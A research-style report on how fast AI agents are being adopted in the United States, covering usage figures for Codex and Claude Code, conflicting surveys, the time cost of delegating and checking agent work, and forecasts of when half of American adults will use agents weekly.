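The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, all paid for by clients, on which an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The other three models in the comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

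The best agent still does worse work than a professional on about six projects in ten. Anthropic released the model to all users in November, according to its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so most people have had little time to use an agent this capable.

Agents score much higher on operating a computer. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests work in ordinary desktop software, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and the other four models scored between 79.5% and 87.2%. Agents can now do most of the clicking and typing, but finishing a whole project to a professional standard is harder, and the models differ more in how well they do it.

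### How many people use OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has published the longest series of user numbers. The table combines figures from its announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), with those reported by 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, 鲍 in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, and 新浪网.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million a week | Codex |
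| Early June | 5 million a week | Codex |
| Mid-July | 8 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| End of September | Over 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The number grew at least thirty-five-fold in under eight months, but what OpenAI counts changed during that time. On the day it launched ChatGPT Work, OpenAI also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. Later figures therefore include people who tried a new function in an app they already had, much as voice assistants reached people through their phones. This change does not affect the fivefold growth before July.

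These totals are worldwide, so American use has to be estimated. The average level at takeoff, 1.7% of American adults, is about 4.6 million people, or 13% of OpenAI's 35 million users. Americans probably make up a larger share. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. If the American share of OpenAI's agent users is the same, about 7.6 million American adults, or 2.8%, use the agents every week.

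That estimate leaves out agents from other companies, of which Anthropic's Claude Code is probably the most important. Its number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, as Anthropic reported in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

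### Companies are well ahead of individuals

OpenAI's researchers compared people with personal accounts, people with company accounts and OpenAI's own staff. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, give these figures for June 2026:

| Measure | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
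| Codex's share of all text generated by Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions (a "skill") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The 17.3% in the first row covers only employees who had used ChatGPT or Codex in those 28 days, so the share of all employees must be lower. The 17.3% was up from just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

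The second row makes agents look more common than they are, because a few heavy users generate most of the text. Among engineers with company accounts, Codex produced 88.3% of all text, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's text. Among legal staff, the shares were 17.6% and 1.9%.

Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI's staff are a poor guide to how other people use AI agents. They have no usage limits, they know the models well, and their employer held training sessions to promote Codex. Even so, adoption there was fast. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex, but by early April it produced about 20% of their AI-generated text, and within another month about 75%.

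The gap in AI use between OpenAI's business customers is widening. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of customers that use AI most intensively with those in the middle. The leading firms generated 2.6 times as much text per user as typical ones in January 2026 and 8.3 times as much in June. By then, the number of Codex users had grown 108-fold since February in legal departments and fivefold in engineering. The legal figure is less impressive than it looks because growth from almost nothing produces large multiples.

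Business surveys cover all kinds of AI, and their results vary widely. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites AI use by about 9% of firms in the US Census Bureau's survey and 72% in one by the consultancy McKinsey. Firm size can explain part of such gaps. In early 2024, an estimated 5.4% of American firms used AI, but those firms employed about 20% of workers. Any share for agents alone would have been lower.

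### Why surveys range from 8% to 68%

The lowest figure comes from a survey of 7,675 American adults that Channel V Media, a New York public relations firm, commissioned in June 2026. In that survey, 8% said they currently used agentic AI (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). The highest comes from SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. Of the 2,026 American adults it surveyed, 68% said they used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

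Channel V Media did not disclose how it defined agents for respondents, and Bacudo's account of the SEON survey gives no definition either. But other figures suggest SEON's respondents understood the word very broadly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI of any kind for personal purposes, the same share who told SEON they used an agent every week. In Channel V Media's survey, no more than 47% of any generation used generative AI at all. Many of SEON's respondents must have been thinking of chatbots, and some may have meant Siri or Alexa.

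Two other surveys fall in between, and they also counted different things:

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel V Media | 7,675 adults | Currently use agentic AI | 8% |
| EMARKETER's *One-third of US adults use AI agents for discovery* | US adults | Use "personal AI agents" regularly or frequently | 33% |
| Storable | 1,000 employed adults | AI completed "a real action" for them in the past six months | 64% |
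| SEON | 2,026 adults | Use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task | 68% |

"Discovery" in EMARKETER's title means finding things, which an ordinary chatbot can do. Storable, a software vendor, included customer service among the actions in its survey, so someone who got a refund through a shop's chatbot could have answered yes.

These answers look too high when compared with user numbers. Taken literally, SEON's figure means that more than 180 million American adults use an agent every week, five times the number who use OpenAI's agents worldwide. Even 8% would be about 21 million adults, and Codex had only 5 million weekly users worldwide when Channel V Media ran its survey. Some of those 21 million used other companies' agents, but others probably defined "agent" more loosely than this report does. The share of American adults using agents in the strict sense in mid-2026 was therefore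 probably below 8%.

Both sponsors gain if agents seem common, so their interests don't explain the gap. SEON benefits if companies worry about agents making payments, and Channel V Media sells services that help brands appear in AI answers. Channel V Media gave more prominence to a different number, the 40% who would let an agent do at least one everyday task, though no more than 12% chose any one task on its list.

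People can also use chatbots heavily without ever having used an agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes 31 people who tried the agents Operator and Manus. Most used chatbots and similar tools frequently, but all were new to agents.

### What people hand over

Writing code is the largest use in every set of records. Software engineering made up nearly half of the million or so agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, and no other field exceeded a few per cent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a similar figure from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where programming accounted for 58% of the text processed. Both figures probably overstate the share of people who use agents this way, because a coding task takes many steps and each step adds to the total.

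**Other office work** is a smaller but growing use of agents. In June 2026 about 20% of Codex users were "knowledge workers", OpenAI's term for people such as analysts and marketers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Use of Claude Code, a tool made for programmers, is shifting the same way. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent on writing documents or analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

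**Research** is hard to measure separately because chatbots now do it themselves. After Anthropic gave Claude web search and a research mode in spring 2025, the share of conversations about searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. In June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT's replies used at least one outside tool, compared with 60.3% for Codex. Some of those ChatGPT replies were simple searches, and others were multi-step tasks that the Codex figures don't include.

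Many people shop with AI, but they mostly use it to choose what to buy. Search Engine Land's *New data* reports that 77% of 1,009 American consumers surveyed had used AI to help with shopping in the past six months. The media agency Horizon Media found that 82% had used it to research or compare products, according to Chain Store Age's *Survey*.

**Paying and booking** with AI agents are still rare. AI handled less than 1% of payments on Black Friday 2026, 송 reports. The services exist. Google's search has taken restaurant reservations for American users since November 2025, and ChatGPT added table booking through Yelp in August 2026. Poor results may put some buyers off. Horizon Media's respondents reported bad experiences with 40% of the purchases they had automated.

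### How often agents act without approval

The best data come from Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action unless they switch approval off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times switched approval off in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work done between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5% for new users. They were more likely than new users to watch the agent work and step in instead of checking every step.

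Most unattended runs are short. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Users could probably have delegated more. The research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is loose because METR measures how long the task takes a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs.

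Users have since given agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of people using Codex on personal accounts gave it at least one task that would take an experienced human eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. An AI model estimated these durations from the users' requests, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

Programmers can usually undo what an agent does, which makes it easier to let one work unsupervised. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some human involvement was visible in 73% of the actions.

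Far fewer people would let an agent spend money on its own. About one in ten consumers trusts agents to complete a transaction without approval, according to Hale's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (2026). In SEON's survey, 50% of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested. People are somewhat more relaxed about smaller chores. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reports that in October 2025 roughly 30% of American adults would let an assistant manage certain personal tasks by itself, such as organising a schedule. These surveys measure willingness, and the share of people who have let an agent do these things is probably smaller.

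### Have agents taken off?

The answer depends on the use:

| Use | Main evidence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Codex grew from under 1 million to 5 million weekly users between February and June 2026 | Yes, around early 2026 |
| Other office work | Codex and ChatGPT Work together grew from 10 million to over 35 million users between July and September 2026 | Probably, in mid-2026 |
| Research | More than a fifth of ChatGPT's replies use a tool | Yes, if a search inside a chatbot counts |
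| Bookings and other errands | 12% of American adults would let an agent book a restaurant | No sign yet |
| Paying | Under 1% of Black Friday payments | No |

The case that coding agents have taken off is strong. The jump in use is very large by Golder and Tellis's rule, it began before OpenAI changed what it counted, and a second company's product grew quickly at the same time. The adaptation phase, from Devin's release to takeoff, lasted a little over a year, compared with an average of six years for post-war household products. But programmers are a small group of unusually willing buyers, and their employers often pay.

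The case for other office work rests on a few months of data. ChatGPT Work also reached people inside a product they wanted for other reasons, as 3D television did. But weekly use is better evidence than television shipments, because someone has to open the tool and give it a task. If the number of weekly users stays as high through 2027, mid-2026 will be the right date.

Smartphones also took off at work before they reached most private buyers. Agents for household errands have not yet begun to spread among consumers. Nearly two years after Operator and more than three and a half after AutoGPT, we still don't know how long they will take to reach mass adoption, or whether they will. The same is true of display glasses, which have been around much longer.

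## Will AI agents meet the same delays?

AI agents will probably avoid some of the delays that held back earlier products but face others. They work on phones and computers that people already own, and many are free to try. But checking an agent's work takes time, and an agent can book a flight or return a pair of shoes only if the airline or shop allows it. Chatbots, the products most similar to agents, had less trouble with both problems and spread very quickly.

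### How fast chatbots spread

Economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since 2024 about generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The table combines the latest figures from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes their results, with earlier ones from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and Nordqvist's *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026).

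| Survey | Adults who use it | Workers who use it for their job | Share of all work hours | Work time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 45% | 33% | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 40.7% | – | – |
| May 2026 | 62% | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The share of adults using generative AI was still 45% in late 2024, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Generative AI therefore reached mass adoption between then and May 2026, at most three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

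Use at work fell by almost five percentage points between May and August 2026. Each survey covers about 3,500 workers, so chance would rarely produce a drop that large. Summer holidays or a change in who answered might explain it, since use among all adults barely moved. One quarter of data is too little to show that use has peaked.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares the spring 2026 figure with the spread of computers. It dates generative AI from February 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, and computers from 1977, when the Apple II and two rivals went on sale. By that count, generative AI took seven years to reach 45% of workers, and computers took sixteen.

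GPT-2 is a questionable starting point. It could continue a passage of text, but it had no app and few people outside research used it. By the definitions used earlier, it was closer to a working prototype than to a first product like the Apple II, which anyone with enough money could buy. The table therefore includes other starting points. One is AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success in 2012 set off the present wave of AI.

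| Clock starts with | AI: years to 45% of workers | Computers: years to 46% of workers | AI faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012, and the microprocessor, 1971 | 13.5 | 22 | 1.6 times |
| GPT-2, 2019, and the Apple II, 1977 | 7.3 | 16 | 2.2 times |
| ChatGPT, 2022, and the IBM PC, 1981 | 3.5 | 12 | 3.4 times |
| ChatGPT, 2022, and the Apple II, 1977 | 3.5 | 16 | 4.6 times |

Generative AI was faster on every clock, so that result doesn't depend on using GPT-2 as the starting point, but the size of the lead does. The last row shows the largest lead, but it mixes two kinds of start date. With the lower figure from August 2026, the lead on the GPT-2 clock shrinks to about 1.8 times.

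Generative AI's lead over computers may be larger than these figures suggest. The Census Bureau asked workers whether they used a computer, without saying what kind, so its early figures include office staff at terminals connected to a mainframe. The comparison with the internet is closer. In 2001, six years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, 42% of workers used it at work. Generative AI spread nearly twice as fast counting from the release of ChatGPT, but no faster counting from GPT-2.

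Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* uses a longer record of household technologies, going back to electricity. Among those that reached 70% of American households, the time needed fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued, a product introduced in 2022 would take about eight years to reach 10% and 12 years to reach 50%. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. Counting from the 2020 release of its predecessor, GPT-3, adds two years and still leaves ChatGPT well ahead of the trend. The trend leaves out products that never reached 70%, so it probably overstates how fast new products usually spread and understates ChatGPT's lead.

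### Wide use, but not deep

Companies have moved more slowly than their workers. Esposito and Zhang report that 24% of American businesses with employees used AI in October 2026. That figure is hard to compare with earlier ones because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. The bureau previously asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and now asks about AI used in any business function. The share rose from 10% under the old question in October 2025 to 17% under the new one a month or so later, mostly because of the change in wording.

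Esposito and Zhang also compare the 24%, which is a share of firms, with the 25% of workers who used computers seven years after the first PCs. Most firms are small and large ones use AI more, so the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of workers those firms employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

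Most of this use is light. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Bick, Blandin and Deming's team found the same pattern when they asked nearly 14,000 workers which parts of their jobs they used AI for. At least one worker in five used it in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half of the people who do a given task used AI for it in fewer than 3% of tasks.

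The chatbot precedent shows that people will try a free program very quickly. But an agent is useful only if people hand it whole tasks, and the surveys show that this is happening much more slowly.

### When delegation saves time

New hardware and high prices, two of the most common causes of past delays, matter little for AI agents. Appel and colleagues argue that AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on existing digital infrastructure and people can use it by typing or speaking. Agents share both advantages. The bigger obstacle is the time people spend explaining tasks and checking results.

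Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. Delegating it takes D minutes of explaining and C minutes of checking, and the agent succeeds with probability R. If the user catches every failure and then does the task by hand, the expected time is D + C + (1 − R)H. This is less than H when

R > (D + C) / H

So the success rate an agent needs is the share of the original time that explaining and checking take up. If the user doesn't check, an error goes unnoticed and takes L minutes to put right later. Delegation then saves time when D + (1 − R)L is less than H, or

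R > 1 − (H − D) / L

The minutes in the table are invented, but plausible.

| Task | By hand (H) | Explaining (D) | Checking (C) | Unnoticed error (L) | Success rate needed, with checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | 300 | 10 | 50 | 1,200 | 20% | 76% |
| Booking a flight | 40 | 5 | 10 | 600 | 38% | 94% |
| Booking a restaurant table | 5 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 40% | 93% |
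| Ordering a taxi | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 100% | 97% |

An agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Claude Fable 5.2 matched a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects. At that success rate, delegating and checking the result would save time on the first three tasks, though barely on the two bookings. Delegating without checking would not save time on any of them.

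Short errands are a poor fit for agents. Ordering a taxi through an app already takes about a minute, so explaining the trip to an agent and confirming the order saves no time, even if the agent never fails. Agents can save more time on long tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can also check much of the work in seconds. Some other tasks take as long to check as to do. To confirm that an agent has found the cheapest flight, a traveller has to repeat the search.

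People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND). Those tools date from early 2025 and today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with self-reports. For example, 80% of people in a McKinsey survey of August 2026 said AI had improved their own productivity (cited in Voloshin, 2026, *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*).

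Having to check agents also limits how many one person can use. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, says people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. If each agent needs six minutes of attention an hour, ten agents take up the whole hour.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, also account for the effort of switching between programs. This favours agents built into software that people already have open, which may partly explain why ChatGPT Work gained users so quickly.

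### Websites, payments and permission

A chatbot can answer a question without anyone else's cooperation, but an agent that runs errands, like a voice assistant, needs shops that accept it, a way to pay, and access to its owner's accounts. These are only partly in place.

The technical standards exist. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol for purchases inside a chatbot, and Google published a protocol in which the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy.

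More than a year later, agents place almost no orders. *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026) reports from Uber's earnings call that agents ordered 500 food deliveries and four rides in the week of Halloween 2026, out of 320 million trips on Uber and Uber Eats. That is fewer than two in a million. *An AI Agent Is Not Your Next Customer* (Brodzinski, 2026) adds that DoorDash, another delivery company, which handles about 10 million deliveries a day, received several hundred agent orders in a quarter. Airbnb's chief executive also described bookings by agents as very low.

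Uber and DoorDash accepted some agent orders, so a missing connection can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation, based on the time calculation, is that ordering a ride or a meal takes little effort. Reluctance to try agents seems less important, since Olson reports that Meta's agent Muse reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks.

Other sites turn agents away. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop, and many websites use services such as Cloudflare to keep out automated visitors, which can include agents working for real customers. The AI Downside's *‘Cloudflare Stopped It’* (2026) collects complaints from users of the forum Hacker News, including one whose agent could not get past Cloudflare to cancel a subscription. The blog documents AI's failings and counts only complaints, so it shows that blocking happens but not how often.

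Website owners have reasons to block AI agents. Their defences are meant to stop fraud and mass copying, and an agent's activity can look much like either. A shop may also earn money from advertisements and suggestions that customers see while browsing, which are of no use to an agent. Unlike General Magic's agents of 1994, today's agents can operate an ordinary website without the owner's help, but the owner can still block them.

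### Liability and habit

If an agent buys the wrong ticket, the customer, the AI company, the airline or the card issuer could bear the loss. Until the parties settle who pays, each has a reason to insist that a person confirm the purchase, which adds to the checking time. Google's signed record is meant to solve this by showing what the customer agreed to.

The best evidence that the risk of serious errors slows adoption comes from comparing occupations. Bick, Blandin and Deming's team compared actual AI use with predictions based on researchers' scores of how much of each job AI could do. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, against a prediction of 61%. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking that documents comply with rules. The team points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. By contrast, about 76% of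 people who repair computers and office machines used AI, roughly double the prediction. The pattern fits the team's explanation, though these jobs differ in other ways too.

Habit seems to be a milder obstacle, because it weakens with use. Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people who did similar work. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference. Experienced users may have been keener from the start, but people have also delegated more over time. The share of Claude conversations in which users delegated a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% by August 2025. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether users had grown more confident or the model had improved.

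Employers can speed up adoption at work, but nobody plays that role for household errands. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which draws on surveys in the United States and Europe, found that AI adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage its use, both within and across countries.

### Computing costs and withheld models

Every step an agent takes uses computing power. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when the combined cost of computing (including retries) and of reviewing and correcting the result is less than the cost of a person doing it. Suppose an hour of someone's time costs $50. If a one-hour task needs 15 minutes of review, delegating it saves money as long as computing costs less than $37.50. For a five-minute errand that needs two minutes of attention, computing must cost less than $2.50.

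Computing costs are likely to matter for errands long before they matter for office work. Business customers seem to care little about these costs so far. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks companies most often gave to Claude tended to cost more than the rarer ones. Consumers are used to free chatbots, and some users quoted by The AI Downside complained that functions they once had for free now counted against a paid allowance. Prices could rise if agents spread faster than companies can build data centres. According to Olson, use of agents would have to grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify current spending on data centres. If demand falls short instead, companies with spare capacity would have a reason to cut prices.

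Developers may also hold back their best agents. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. AT&T also delayed the public's access to a working technology, the mobile phone, but it had an older business to protect, whereas Anthropic's stated reason is safety.

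A pause by one developer probably has little effect on adoption. Customers keep the agents they already have, which most barely use, and can switch to a competitor. A longer pause by every leading developer would matter more, particularly for errands that people won't delegate until agents make fewer mistakes.

### The case that change will be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades.

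Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which both men reviewed in draft, sets out their argument in four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use them, and organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage depends on the one before. Developers also need lessons from real use to improve the earlier stages, so faster research alone can't speed up the whole process for long.

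The argument is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The problem appeared only when hospitals used the tool, and such trials take time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system can't learn it from documents.

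They also object to comparing adoption rates without asking how much people use a product. According to the early estimates they cite, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 (the later figure is 45%), but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By that measure, they argue, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. Two years later, the share of work hours was still only 5.3%. These low shares are a good reason to doubt that AI has already changed most work, but they can't show that the PC spread faster, because the Census Bureau did not ask in 1984 how many hours people spent on computers.

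Employment records also count against a sudden change. Esposito and Zhang modelled a 50% improvement in what AI can do with a given amount of computing. If it arrived all at once, paid hours would fall by 4.6% within a year. If it spread over seven years, the fall would never exceed about 0.25%. American payrolls showed no such sudden drop up to March 2026, which rules out the sudden version but would fit either slow change or no change.

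Some of the evidence in *AI as Normal Technology* is out of date. In 2025 the essay described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but programmers have since taken up agents faster than almost any group has taken up any product described in this report. Mistakes are easiest to find and undo in software, so this fast adoption fits the rest of the argument better than it first appears.

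### The case that agents will speed up their own adoption

Those who expect rapid change argue that history is a poor guide because earlier technologies could not help install themselves. Factories, for example, had to rebuild around the electric motor. In this view, which Sarma and colleagues trace to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among others, a capable agent would adapt to the organisation by learning on the job, as a new employee does, and solving problems that stood in the way of its use. Competition would push firms to adopt it quickly.

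Agents can already operate ordinary desktop software through the screen, so a company doesn't have to rebuild its systems for them. Adoption can also be very fast where an employer wants it, as it was in OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams.

But OpenAI's staff are a special case, and skill does not solve every problem. Appel and colleagues concluded that a lack of the right background information may hold back complex uses, and that collecting and organising it would be expensive for some firms. Advocates of rapid change can answer that agents could do much of that work themselves. Their case is weaker when a company refuses to let agents in, since Amazon could block even an agent that filled in its order form perfectly.

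Some evidence from new businesses supports the argument from competition. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies from 2026 that found 10% to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI can help most with starting a company. Firms that use AI more broadly also tend to perform better, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, though successful firms may have more money to spend on it.

But competition can take a long time to work. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms founded in 1978 or later held 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, so older firms still employed more than half of workers after 20 years. Computers spread through offices during this period, but new firms would have replaced some old ones anyway. Adopting agents too quickly can also backfire. Olson reports that Australia's Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 45 customer-service jobs when it introduced agents, then reversed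 the decision after calls surged.

Sarma and colleagues point out that present data may not settle the dispute. Advocates of rapid change can always say that slow adoption today is no guide to far more capable systems. They may be right, but then no current adoption figure could be evidence against their view.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about when most people will use agents. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about when AI will transform the economy, a much later milestone than use by half of adults. Half of adults were using generative AI when it took up about 6% of work hours, so agents could also become common long before they change most jobs. The arguments for delay apply most to errands that involve money, health or the law, and least to tasks that a user can check at a glance and easily undo.

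## What forecast for AI agents does the record give?

The record suggests that half of American adults will be giving an AI agent a multi-step task every week by about 2034. That date is the middle of a very wide range, with about a 30% chance of this happening by the end of 2030 and about a 25% chance of it not happening by 2050. These figures come from the history of earlier products, a few judgements about which of them agents resemble, and arithmetic that anyone can redo with other numbers. A journalist used a similar method in 2013, and enough time has passed to check his forecast.

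### A 30-year rule, tested on self-driving cars

After Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse, died in July 2013, Timothy B. Lee of *The Washington Post* wrote about why the public took three decades to adopt his invention (Drobnis, 2013, *Thirty years from prototype to product…the mouse*). Lee borrowed Buxton's idea that a computing breakthrough typically takes 30 years to go from laboratory prototype to ubiquity. He added the example of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, which began in 1969, about 30 years before most Americans had internet access.

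Lee then applied the rule to cars, as quoted in Mother Jones' *Here's Why It Takes So Long* (2013). He counted from 2005, when engineers built the first car that could drive itself long distances, and expected commercial self-driving cars in the 2020s and wide adoption in the 2030s.

The first half of the forecast was right. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. According to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026), it now operates in 15 American cities. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and was giving over 400,000 a week by February 2026.

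The second half is still undecided. Even if a different person took each of those 400,000 rides, the riders would make up only about 0.15% of American adults. If weekly rides tripled every year, they would equal half of the adult population by mid-2031. If they grew by 50% a year, they would reach that level in mid-2040, just too late for Lee to be right. The slower rate is the more recent one. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's rides in California rose 50% in the year to September 2026, and that its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months of that year, which may have slowed growth.

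Lee's success is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because he allowed a ten-year window for each event and chose a starting date that favored the rule. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle, Navlab 5, steered itself across most of the United States while people worked the pedals. If Lee had counted from then, the rule would have put self-driving cars everywhere by 2025.

The rule also fails for chatbots. Counting from GPT-2, the 2019 language model, it predicts wide use in 2049, but half of American adults were using generative AI by May 2026 at the latest. For agents, counting from AutoGPT in 2023, it predicts 2053. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and win permission city by city, while a chatbot needs only a phone that its user already owns. A single rule can't fit both, so a forecast for agents has to start with whether they are more like robotaxis or chatbots.

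### Published forecasts and how they have done

Few published forecasts concern agents in the strict sense, and fewer still have reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also show how much the wording of a question matters. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

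**Work hours.** The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, universities and policy. Its median member expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel's forecasts for earlier years were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027 (prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*). Growth at a constant rate between those two would give 5.7% in 2026. Bick, Blandin and Deming's surveys found 6.3% in May and 5.3% in August, so the panel's forecast is on course.

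**Shopping.** The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through purchases completed by agents, and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades both parts as misses. Of the 69 predictions the report has graded since 2018, 33 were hits and 13 were partly right. The predictions carry no probabilities, so the 48% hit rate is little help in judging how confident anyone should have been in each.

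**Daily use.** Traders on the play-money market *Will more than half the US population actively work with AI daily* at one point put the chance of this happening by 2027 at 45%, though they disagreed in the comments about what "daily" meant. It will almost certainly not happen, because only 19% of American adults used AI on at least six days a week in August 2026, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. A similar question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*, is still open. One factor listed there is that the PC's history points to 30% by 2030.

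*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that AI will spread slowly through the economy, as does Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*. The low share of work hours spent using AI supports this forecast so far, though individuals took up chatbots quickly.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described personal-assistant agents in mid-2025 that could order food but were not widely used. In the same period, it had coding agents beginning to change programmers' work. Both parts came true, though coding agents took off some months later than the scenario suggests.

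Most of the forecasts that missed expected people to delegate errands to AI or use it constantly sooner than they did. Forecasts about work were more accurate, where surveys had already shown a trend.

### Three reference classes

Mass adoption here means that, in a single week, at least half of American adults have an AI agent carry out at least one task that takes several steps in other software. A web search inside a chatbot doesn't count. A survey could check whether this has happened. The forecast period starts in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator.

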